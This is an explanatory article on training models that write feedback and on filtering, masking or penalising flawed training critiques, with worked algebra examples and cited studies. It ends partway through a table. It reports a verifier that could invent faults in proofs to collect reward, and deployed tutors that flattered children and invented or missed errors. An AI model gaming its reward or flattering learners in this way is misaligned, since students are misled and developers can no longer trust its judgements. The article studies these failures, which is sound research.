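# Whether to remove incorrect or harmful examples when training models that write feedback, and how such examples are used instead

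## What is a generative feedback model, and where do bad examples enter its training?

A generative feedback model is a language model that writes critiques, which are comments on what is right or wrong in a piece of work and why. The work might be a pupil's algebra, a change to a program, a mathematical proof or another model's answer. Developers train these models on examples of feedback, many of which are wrong, vague or unkind. Whether to remove the bad examples depends on details of how training works.

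Critics are the clearest example of generative feedback models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model for code, CriticGPT, which takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer.

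Code-review generators take a diff, a record of the lines a programmer added and deleted, and write a comment that a reviewer might leave. Tutor models reply to a student's attempt. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 students in UK secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted and approved over 76% with at most a character or two changed.

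Verifiers judge whether a solution is correct, many without writing anything. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides trained verifiers partly by what they output. Discriminative verifiers output a score, and generative ones write a critique or judgement. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a problem about a man who replaces cable with streaming services, two of which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The solution treats $10 as the price of both, so it gets $8 for the pair instead of $16. A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier worked through the steps in writing, found the error, and gave the solution 0.0015.

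A model that writes feedback can also give a student a false reason, a risk that score-only models don't have, even when their scores are wrong. The generative model learns from whole paragraphs, any sentence of which may be bad, while a score-only model's training label is a single number.

### Tokens, context and target

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model on existing text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities). The adjustments raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the text is true.

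*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training runs over billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular jobs with far fewer examples, perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands, each with an input and a desired output. The input is context for the model's predictions, and the output is the target, the text the model learns to produce. In practice, developers join the two into one sequence and run the model over all of it, but they set the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to zero for the input so that only the output contributes to it.

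Saunders and colleagues trained their critic this way. The source passage, the topic and the answer being criticized were all context, and only the human-written critique was a training target.

In dialogue data, the same bad remark can enter training more than once. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) splits each tutoring conversation into turns and uses every tutor turn as a target, with everything before it as context. A bad tutor remark early in a conversation is therefore a target once and part of the context for every later target.

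### Flawed work and flawed feedback

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x+2) = 15. The student writes 3x+2 = 15, then 3x = 13, and gets x = 13/3. The 3 should have multiplied the 2 as well, which gives 3x+6 = 15 and x = 3. The example is invented but the mistake is a familiar one: Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, use the same slip to illustrate what students commonly do. Here are three comments a tutor might make:

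- Sound: "The 3 must also multiply the 2, so x = 3."
- False: "Your mistake is in the last step. You divided 13 by 3 wrongly."
- Harmful: "If you still can't expand a bracket, you're too stupid for algebra."

The student's lines are flawed work, while the false comment and the insult are flawed feedback. A feedback model has to read flawed work in order to learn to comment on it, so it is a mistake to group the two together as "bad data", as people often do. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code, and found that critique data from unmodified answers produced worse critics. The training data also needs some correct work. Petukhova and colleagues added 3,769 examples in which the student was right, so that their tutor would not always assume an error.

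Flawed work can be an input or a training target, depending on what the model is for. A tutoring model only needs to read incorrect algebra, while a simulated student has to produce it. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models to make student errors for use as simulated students. Models that learned a single misconception applied it to problems where it didn't belong, unless the training data also contained correct solutions.

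Sound feedback often quotes the error ("you wrote 3x+2 = 15"), and CriticGPT's critiques do so by design. A good target can therefore contain wrong algebra, and a search for wrong statements would flag many good critiques. Feedback is flawed because of what it asserts about the work or how it treats the person.

Definitions of sound feedback differ. In the critic-training rubric from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), sound feedback is specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive. Petukhova and colleagues want a tutor's reply to be factual and clear, show that there is a mistake, address the misconception behind it, and avoid giving away the final answer. The sound comment above doesn't meet that last standard because it tells the student that x = 3, though it would be fine as a note to a teacher marking the work.

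The false comment correctly implies that the student's answer is wrong but gives a false reason, which the student may well not notice. This combination causes trouble throughout this subject. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of model-written feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. In one easily spotted error, the model invented birds and fishes in feedback on a question about cats and dogs, which is probably harmless. The study treats convincing errors as the greater long-term worry because students learn wrong concepts from them without anyone noticing.

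### Where the flawed feedback comes from

Much of the feedback in training data comes from people. Code-review datasets pair diffs with comments that reviewers left on public projects, and the reviewers did not write those comments as training data. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) counts a comment as valid if it clearly states an issue and what to do about it. "Why do we have this flag?" fails that test. In a sample of 270 comments from the training set of CodeReviewer, a widely used benchmark, 98 (36%) failed. An earlier team had found a rate of 32% in the benchmark's test set.

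Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, got a higher figure, 184 of 383 pairs, or 48%. The gap may be largely due to their definition, which includes 61 comments that depend on something outside the diff, such as code elsewhere in the same file. Without them, the share falls to 32%. But there is good reason to include them, because a comment can be true and useful to the programmer who received it and still be a poor training target. A model that reads only the diff has no way to work out such a comment, so it learns to guess. Whether some examples are bad therefore depends on what context the model's developer supplies.

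Models write flawed feedback too, and developers also train on that. To train one of their verifiers, Zhang and colleagues needed written explanations of why solutions were right or wrong. They point out that if a model writes the explanations and only those with the correct verdict are kept, the remaining ones are often poor, since a guess between "yes" and "no" is right half the time. So they first showed the writing model a reference solution, and then checked the verdicts.

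Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, can introduce the same fault. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The first version of the reward depended only on the score and the format, so a verifier could invent a problem in a flawed proof, give the right score and collect full reward. Shao and colleagues added a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's accuracy on the proof scores stayed the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The size of the gain deserves some caution, because the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the reward.

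Finally, some developers make flawed feedback on purpose. Petukhova and colleagues had one model write a good tutor reply and another make it worse, for instance by having it miss the student's misconception. They made 29,390 preference pairs this way, each with two outputs for the same input and one marked better. On inspection, the replies meant to be less clear were often just paraphrases of the good ones.

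### One loss, six treatments

The main options for using a bad example in training differ in how much each token counts. A weighted loss makes this explicit:

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability that the model gives it after the earlier tokens, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum runs over the whole sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning gives weight 0 to the tokens in the student's algebra and weight 1 to those in the tutor's comment. By default, then, the model is trained to produce the tutor's comment, good or bad, with the student's flawed work only as context.

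A model continuing the comment "Your mistake is in the" might give "division" a probability of 0.6 and "bracket" 0.1. If the training text continues with "division" at weight 1, that token adds −log 0.6, about 0.51, to the loss, and training reduces the loss by raising the 0.6. At weight 0, which is called loss masking, the token adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the context and can affect the prediction of later tokens. At weight −1 the token adds −0.51, so training reduces the loss by lowering the 0.6. This doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, which might be to "bracket" or to another wrong word.

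*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for toxic text. Risky tokens get either zero loss or a penalty based on log(1 − p). The advantage of this penalty is that it has a lower bound, whereas with a plain negative weight the loss keeps falling without limit as p approaches zero.

Reinforcement learning also produces negative weights, without anyone choosing them token by token. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples several critiques, rewards each one and subtracts the group's average reward, so below-average critiques get negative weights. Suppose four critiques of the student's algebra are each rewarded 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. If two have the correct verdict, they get +0.5 each and the other two get −0.5 each. But a critique that reaches the correct verdict while wrongly blaming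 the division gets the same +0.5 as one that names the bracket. *EnGRICH* therefore gives critiques with the correct verdict extra reward for covering the right points.

The table applies six treatments to the false comment, "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly."

| Treatment | What the developer does | Weight on the bad text | Is the bad text ever a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Deletes the example before training (filtering) | None: the text is gone | No |
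| Rewrite it | Puts a comment about the bracket in its place | None: the new text gets 1 | No |
| Keep it as context | Leaves it in and trains on what follows, such as a correction | 0 | No |
| Label it | Puts a "bad feedback" marker before it and trains on both | 1 | Yes |
| Penalise it | Trains the model to make it less probable | Negative | No, training pushes away from it |
| Show it in a prompt | Gives it to a trained model as a negative exemplar, an instance of what not to write | None: no training takes place | No |

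Deleting an example because its comment is bad also deletes the student's attempt, which was useful. Rewriting the comment keeps the attempt, but someone has to write the better version.

Labelling is the only treatment in which the model practises writing the bad text, and Wang and colleagues object to it for that reason. But whether the model does this depends on where the label goes. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to read a question, an answer and a critique, then say whether the critique was valid and helpful. There the label comes last and is the target, so the model only reads a bad critique as context.

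Developers can use bad examples in more than one way within a single training step. When every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, Li and colleagues pick one and have the model revise it. They give the model a list of the points the critique missed or misstated, but not the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original and receives a positive weight, while the failed critiques left in the group receive negative weights.

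## How does a model learn to repeat wrong feedback, and what harm follows?

A model is more likely to repeat a false comment if the tutors in its training data often made similar comments on similar work.

### Why training copies errors

Suppose the data contain many attempts with the bracket slip described earlier, where a student turns 3(x+2) into 3x+2. In a share q of these examples the tutor wrongly blames the division, and in the rest the tutor rightly blames the bracket. If the model gives the false comment probability p and the sound one 1 − p, its average loss is

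L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model makes the false comment exactly as often as the tutors did. With q = 0.6, a model that matches the data has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gave the false comment a probability of only 10% would have a loss of 1.42, and further training would raise that probability towards 60%.

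With enough data, a model can match the proportions of right and wrong feedback separately for each kind of work it can tell apart. For example, the training feedback might be wrong on 10% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, always with the same mistake. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, 35% of the comments are wrong. A model that picks comments at random according to its probabilities will also be wrong 35% of the time. If the model always gives its likeliest comment instead, its error rate rises to 50%, because it is right on every easy problem and wrong on every hard one.

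An overall score can hide the model's failure on hard problems. If nine in ten problems are easy, 15% of the tutors' comments are wrong but only 10% of the model's are, so the model scores better than the tutors even though its comments on hard problems are all wrong. When easy and hard problems are equally common, a cruder model might do better. If it couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would learn only that 65% of comments are sound, and its most likely comment would always be sound.

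Scattered errors do less damage. Suppose the wrong 60% on hard problems consists of six different mistakes, each with a 10% share. The sound comment, at 40%, is now the likeliest, so a model that gives its likeliest comment is right on the hard problems too. (A model that picks at random is still wrong on 60% of them.)

There is some evidence that models can give more accurate feedback after training on real comments, even when some of those comments are wrong. In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, Pădurean, Phung and colleagues asked programming students to act as tutors and collected 1,920 comments on 30 buggy programs. In a sample of 300 comments, 77.3% were correct. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, on nearly all the comments, including the wrong ones, and then had the models comment on the same 30 programs. Experts judged 86.7% and 88.3% of the models'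 comments correct, up from 56.7% and 55.0% before fine-tuning. About 60 students wrote about each program, so their different mistakes could well have averaged out. Pădurean and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models became familiar with the domain and wrote shorter comments, which left less room for error. They saw no sign that the models had learned the students' misconceptions, but the test was small and provides little evidence about programs the students never saw.

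Feedback from a single model is more likely to repeat the same mistake. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* describes a statistics mock exam in which 167 of GPT-4's 2,389 comments (7%) contained an error. Thirteen of the 38 tasks had no errors, while two tasks together had at least 64. In one of the two, GPT-4 used the wrong table and gave nearly half the students the wrong quartiles. In the other, it treated a yes/no variable for whether a household has children as the number of children. A new model trained on these comments would have close to an even chance of getting the quartile question wrong, even though 93% of the comments were free of errors.

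### What the learned faults look like

Models learn habits in the same way. Suppose 95% of the training examples contain a mistake. A model that can't tell whether a new piece of work is correct gets the lowest loss by assuming a mistake 95% of the time, so it will invent errors in good work. If most of the training comments are approving, it will tend to miss errors and flatter people.

Deployed models have all of these faults, though it is hard to know how much their training data is responsible. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, recorded 23 German schoolchildren working in Scratch, a language in which children program by joining blocks. Gemini 2.5 Flash watched their screens and tutored them by voice. It invented an error when it told a child to switch to a block the child was already using. It missed one when it said "Now the blocks are nested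 correctly" about blocks that were not. It also flattered a child who told it the program didn't run right. The child complained to someone else in the room that the tutor "says that is great".

Vague comments are harder to measure. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automatic evaluator scored four commercial models' replies to students' written mistakes. The models identified the mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases but gave an actionable next step in only 46.5% to 63.5%. Jacobs and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The tutor gave a clear next action or question in 95.8% of its turns but missed many errors. The tests differ too much to show which result is typical, since one used stored text conversations and the other used a live screen. Clear instructions can also be wrong, as they were in 19.7% of the Scratch tutor's turns.

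Code review offers examples of overstated criticism and of right verdicts for wrong reasons. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models each review 90 patches, or proposed code changes, to the web framework Django at three effort settings. Fifty-five of the patches were wrong, although they had passed a benchmark's standard tests. The models rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of those reviews, the complaint was about a real defect that the project's official fix shares, so it was true but a poor reason to reject the patch.

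The models also rejected wrong patches 205 times. In 146 of these reviews they named the defect for which the patch had been classed as wrong, in 23 they named part of it, and in 36 they named something else. Some of those 36 probably identified a different real defect, so 36 is an upper limit on right verdicts for wrong reasons. It was more common for a model to describe the defect and accept the patch anyway, which happened in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. Language models did all this sorting and no person checked it, so the exact counts are uncertain.

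### Training a verifier on right answers with bad reasons

Developers usually label a solution for training by checking only its final answer, so they can teach a verifier to approve bad reasoning without noticing. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had Llama-2 7B, a small and now old model, answer yes/no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning. It got 59% right, not much better than guessing. GPT-4, given the relevant facts to check against, judged that only 19% of the solutions with right answers also had valid reasoning, so only about 11% of all the solutions had both.

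Kawabata and Sugawara then built three training sets of the same size. All three used solutions with wrong answers as the bad examples, and differed in what they presented as good:

- Low quality: wrong solutions with the right final answer swapped in.
- Baseline: any solution with the right answer.
- High quality: solutions with the right answer and reasoning that GPT-4 had accepted.

At test time, each verifier chose among five solutions to a question. One was fully valid, two had the right answer with bad reasoning, and two had a wrong answer and bad reasoning. Random choice would find the valid solution 20% of the time and a right answer 60% of the time.

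The verifier trained on the low-quality set found the valid solution at close to the chance rate. The one trained on the high-quality set did significantly better than the baseline. When Kawabata and Sugawara replaced the baseline's good examples with validated ones, 10% at a time, verifiers got better at finding the valid solution, but the rate at which they chose right answers barely changed.

They also tried a way to choose good examples without GPT-4. Llama-2 compared eight right-answer solutions in a knockout tournament, and the winner became the training example. The resulting verifiers found the valid solution more often on all three sets of questions:

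| Questions | Baseline | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 38.9% | 53.1% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 36.0% | 40.9% |

The gain on DROP was small, probably because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. Bigger tournaments made the verifiers worse. Llama-2 tended to pick longer explanations, and each extra round added to that bias.

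These verifiers output only a score, so the experiment shows them learning to approve bad reasoning, not to write it. The problem should be at least as serious for a model that writes feedback, because it is trained to produce the bad explanation itself.

### Error rates in deployed feedback

Error rates vary widely with the task. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) checked comments on handwritten exams from a computer graphics course. The table lists the result with the other recent measurements.

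| Source | Model and task | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6, handwritten exams | 221 comments on lost marks, from 20 papers | 5 inaccurate, 11 partly accurate |
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | GPT-4, statistics mock exam | 2,389 comments to 70 students | An error in 11% of comments on wrong answers and 3% of comments on right ones |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, live Scratch tutoring | 1,170 turns with 23 children | A central factual error in 17.0%, an invented error in 4.1%; an existing error missed in 61.5% of 603 error-related turns |
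| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, code review | 810 reviews of 90 patches | 45–78% of wrong patches accepted, 6–20% of correct ones rejected, depending on the setting |

Much of the difference comes from what the model was given. Both exam graders had the teacher's own answers or marking scheme, which removes most of the difficulty. Even then, only 3 of 11 comments on students' drawings were accurate in AlGhamdi's sample, and AlGhamdi, who taught the course, was the only person checking. The Scratch tutor had only a task description and a view of the screen. Model-written feedback was much worse a few years ago, at least on code. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites a study by Balse and colleagues in which 15 of 30 explanations of students' bugs contained a false statement.

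Tests outside the classroom can greatly underestimate how often a tutor misses errors. Before the lessons, one of the researchers tried the Scratch tutor in a quiet room on 24 typical student errors. It missed the error in 15.7% of the relevant turns, compared with 61.5% when children used it in the lessons. Google updated the model between the test and the lessons, which might explain part of the gap. Some of the misses are also forgivable, because the tutor said something true about another part of the program.

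The code-review figures call for more caution. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose wrong patches that were hard to catch, and for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the patch got wrong. Some of the acceptances may therefore have been reasonable. Two of the three authors work for a company that builds a tool of this kind, though the results would not help sell it.

None of these studies traces an error back to training data. Developers who use AI reviewers often blame missing context instead, which cleaning the training data wouldn't supply. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% pointed to unwritten knowledge about the project and 28% to code or documents outside the change under review.

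### Who acts on the wrong feedback

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research suggesting that telling students that a wrong answer is correct is especially harmful, because they find this kind of feedback error harder to detect. The Scratch tutor missed errors far more often than it invented them. Nine of the 23 children trusted it to always be correct, even though they had watched a video explaining that it could be wrong.

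Older students also forgive a tutor's mistakes. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students who noticed a mistake usually explained it away or played it down. One student said that a piece of code discarded the non-string variables when it discarded the string ones, and the AI tutor accepted the description. The student realised this only after seeing the model answers, and said that "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess". Without those answers, the student would probably have kept misreading the code.

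Software developers ignore most of what AI reviewers write, which limits the harm from wrong comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. But the least experienced developers acted on AI comments at five times the rate of the most experienced, and they are presumably the least able to spot a wrong one.

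A false comment can also return to the training data. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing a problem are three separate events. A developer might close a discussion just to get rid of a mistaken comment, and anyone who then collects "resolved" comments as examples of good feedback will include that one.

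Wrong feedback sometimes does surprisingly little harm when a model uses it to revise its own answer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a harmful request, critique its answer against a written principle, and rewrite it. They inspected samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms", but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

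The likely reason is that the model didn't need the critique. It was already instructed to remove anything harmful when revising, and when Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, large models did about as well. Only small models clearly benefited from critiques. An improved revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique behind it was accurate. The same result shouldn't be expected in algebra, where "fix your answer" doesn't identify the error, and a critique that wrongly faults the division could lead the model to redo a correct step. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their next model on the revisions without the critiques, so it wasn't trained on the bad ones.

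A reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model on the scores, can be much more sensitive to wrong feedback. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of answers with a model-written critique attached to each answer. They measured accuracy as how often the reward model scored the better answer higher, so random guessing would get 50%. For a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 55% to 75%. Critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it from 55% to 43%, and lowered accuracy on safety questions from 60% to 39%.

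The weak critiques did almost no damage to a reward model built on a larger, 35-billion-parameter base model. Its accuracy fell by one point on safety questions and rose by two on reasoning. The small model's accuracy on ordinary chat also rose, from 20% to 57%. But 20% is far below chance, which suggests that something was wrong with the small model even without critiques, and Ye and colleagues report that its training was sensitive to the settings they chose. They also didn't separate false critiques from those that were merely vague or badly written. Still, a developer who used that small reward model would train the next model to prefer the worse answer on most of the safety questions.

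## How is flawed feedback found and removed before training?

Developers who filter critiques usually can't tell directly which ones are sound, so they check something easier, such as whether the critique's verdict is right, and delete the critiques that fail.

A filter can be judged by its precision, the share of the critiques it keeps that are sound, and its recall, the share of all the sound critiques that it keeps. If a dataset has 50 sound critiques and 50 flawed ones, and a filter keeps 30 of the sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones, its precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). When precision is low, many of the critiques used as training targets are flawed. A filter with low recall discards many sound critiques, which matters less if there are plenty of them, unless the discarded ones are mostly of one kind.

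### Checking the verdict

The easiest filter to apply requires the developer to know already whether the work being critiqued is correct, as with solutions to maths problems that have known answers. A model reads a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and ends with a verdict on whether the solution is correct. The developer keeps the critique only if the verdict is right.

The damage from guessing, which Zhang and colleagues warned about, is easy to work out. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques, of which 40 are sound and 60 end in a guess. All 40 sound ones pass, and so do about 30 of the guesses. The developer keeps 70 critiques, 30 of them unsound, so the precision is only 57%. More generally, if a share s of the critiques is sound and the rest guess between two verdicts, the precision is

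s / (s + (1 − s)/2) = 2s / (1 + s)

This comes to 18% when s is 0.1 and 89% when s is 0.8, so the check works well only if the model is already a good critic. It works worse if most solutions are wrong, because a model that always answers "wrong" will usually pass. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

Zhang and colleagues gave the writing model reference solutions, which help by raising s, the share of critiques that are sound. A model that can compare a student's 3x + 2 = 15 with the reference's 3x + 6 = 15 can find the error with little guessing. If the reference increased the number of sound critiques from 40 to 80 in 100, the verdict check would keep 90, of which only 10 would be unsound. The reference can be any model-written solution with the right final answer, so no person has to write one. They left the reference out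 of the verifier's training input because the verifier won't have one in use. The risk is that a critique written with the reference in view may contain a claim that the verifier can't work out without it, just as a code-review comment may depend on code outside the diff.

The finished verifier raised the share of school maths problems solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among another model's solutions. This gain reflects the whole method, not just the filter.

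The check also keeps critiques that give a false reason for the right verdict, such as the one that blames the division, and it can remove sound ones. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labeled "correct", so the check removes a critique that points out the bad reasoning and keeps one that praises it.

### Checking whether the work improves

A stricter test is whether the critique helps fix the work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMC*, used this test to train a critic for questions about charts, diagrams and other images. They had a model solve each question step by step in many ways, then found pairs of solutions that matched up to some step, after which one was correct and the other wrong. The same model compared the solutions in each pair and wrote a critique of the wrong one.

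Liu and colleagues filtered the critiques by giving the model the question, the wrong solution and the critique, and asking for ten refinements. They kept the critique if at least three of the ten reached the right answer. They also left out most multiple-choice and true/false questions, where lucky guesses are common.

As with the revisions in *Constitutional AI*, the model might have fixed its answer without the critique. The table shows how often a critique passes, assuming the ten attempts are independent.

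| Chance that each refinement is right | Chance that the critique passes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% |

On an easy question, the model might get half its new attempts right regardless of the critique, so an empty critique such as "check your work" would pass the filter 95% of the time. On a hard question, a sound critique might raise the model's chance of success from zero to 10% and still fail the filter 93% of the time. A fairer test would compare the ten refinements with ten attempts made without the critique. Liu and colleagues' filter doesn't include this comparison, which would double the number of attempts needed.

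The check also favours critiques that give the answer away, since the model only has to copy it. Liu and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier critic, Critic-V, and say that their own critic identifies errors without revealing the answer. But one of their example critiques includes the final answer, that a maximum "should be at x = 3". Such a critique would probably pass the check even if its explanation were false, and it would be a poor example for a tutor to follow.

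The filter's measured benefit was small. Liu and colleagues tested their critics on MathVista, a set of maths questions with images. The answering model got 58.9% right with an untrained critic, 63.3% with a critic trained on all the critiques, and 64.8% with one trained on the filtered set. Adding a component that scores each answer to decide whether it needs another revision helped more, raising accuracy to 68.1%.

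Bad critiques lead to good revisions more often on some tasks than on others. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. They also reused a single critique of one answer for all of the larger model's answers to the same question. For the "worst" condition, they chose, where possible, a critique that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was right.

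| Critique | IFEval (following instructions precisely) | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Worst | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Random | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Best | 90.9% | 92.4% |

On IFEval, scores rose ten points even with the worst critiques, probably because a second attempt helps regardless of the critique's content. An outcome check would therefore pass many bad critiques there. It would be more informative on the science questions, where critique quality mattered much more.

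When Jin and colleagues filter critiques for training, they require the revised answer to be right and use a rubric to check that the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. They added the rubric because the outcome check alone may keep critiques that are vague or had nothing to do with the improvement. Many flawed critiques can pass their outcome check, because it uses one refinement instead of ten and doesn't require the original answer to be wrong. If the model was right and stays right, any critique passes. They didn't measure how much the rubric helps. Flawed critiques that remain may do less damage here than in a critic's training data, because the larger model doesn't learn to write critiques. Jin and colleagues use them only as context, and train the model to answer as it would have with the critique in view.

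### Asking other models

For a large dataset, another model usually applies the rubric. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MultiCritique, in which four models critiqued each of about 32,100 answers. Each critique is a list of separate complaints, each with a location, a description, a suggested fix, a type and a severity. GPT-4 then read all the complaints about an answer together and sorted them into seven categories, with penalties set by people. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the student's algebra, where the only mistake is in expanding the bracket.

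| Category | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and helpful | 0 | "The 3 must also multiply the 2." |
| Criticises something that is fine | 5 | "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly." |
| Wrong description of the flaw | 4 | "You lost a minus sign when you expanded the bracket." |
| Wrong suggestion | 4 | "Change 3x + 2 to 3x + 5." |
| Wrong type | 2 | The complaint files the mistake under "style". |
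| Wrong severity | 1 | The complaint calls the mistake negligible. |
| Reasonable but unhelpful suggestion | 1 | "Copy out the question first." |

Finally, GPT-4 merged the accurate complaints into a single critique and corrected or dropped the others. This keeps more of the accurate complaints than deleting every critique that contains a false one. The process cost about $0.29 per critique, while Lan and colleagues put the cost of a human-written one at $8.

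A small model trained on the merged critiques wrote slightly better critiques than one trained on GPT-4's alone, scoring 5.17 out of 10 against 5.07. But GPT-4 gave those scores, so it was partly grading its own editing. In a more independent test, other models tried to fix maths and coding answers using the critiques. They succeeded 20.9% of the time with critiques from the model trained on merged critiques, and 18.4% with critiques from the one trained on GPT-4's alone.

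GPT-4's sorting was noisy enough to affect training. Lan and colleagues also used the penalties to build preference pairs of better and worse critiques for reinforcement learning. They checked each pair by having four small models revise the answer eight times with each critique, and kept the pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning raised the model's critique score from 5.71 to 6.07 with this second filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without the filter.

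*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, which checks a model's scores against preference labels. It starts from pairs of answers in which one is labeled better, most of them by people. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each critique. The pair and its critiques are removed from the data unless the better answer has the higher average score.

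Filtering pairs of answers by average score can let bad critiques through. If nine critiques give the better answer 8 and the tenth gives it 2 for an invented fault, the average is 7.4, and the pair is kept as long as the other answer's average is lower. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which Llama either ranks the critiques and keeps the top two for each answer or writes summaries of all ten. Summarizing should remove errors that appear in only one critique. Neither method is likely to catch a mistake that Llama makes every time, because Llama also wrote the critiques.

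The resulting reward models scored 90.5% with ranking and 89.6% with summaries on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers. A reward model trained on the same preference data without critiques scored 86.4%. Accuracy was lower without the filtering, particularly on difficult chat questions.

### Cleaning up developers' reactions

Companies that use AI code reviewers collect a huge number of free labels, because developers accept, reject or ignore each comment. The labels are poor, since a developer in a hurry may ignore a good comment. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptRM*, tried to clean 74,876 reactions from a large internet company, a third of each kind. They wanted a model that would block bad AI comments before developers saw them, but such a model could also filter the training data of a comment writer. Their method has four steps:

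1. Build six training sets. Rejected comments are the bad examples and accepted ones the good examples, except that ignored comments make up between 0% and 50% of the good ones.
2. Train a model on each set. The more ignored comments a model has seen as good examples, the more reluctant it is to call a comment bad.
3. Try different combinations of these models, with majority or unanimous voting, on 100 or 1,000 comments that senior engineers have labelled. Choose the combination with the best ratio of bad comments blocked to good ones blocked, provided it blocks at least 40% of the bad ones.
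4. Relabel all the reactions with the winning combination, and train the final model on the new labels.

Yu and colleagues tested the result on an equal mix of good and bad comments about public GitHub projects. The precision and recall in the table follow from the two blocking rates and describe the comments that get through.

| Filter | Bad comments blocked | Good comments blocked | Precision | Recall |
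|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Trained on the raw reactions | 78.0% | 39.2% | 73% | 61% |
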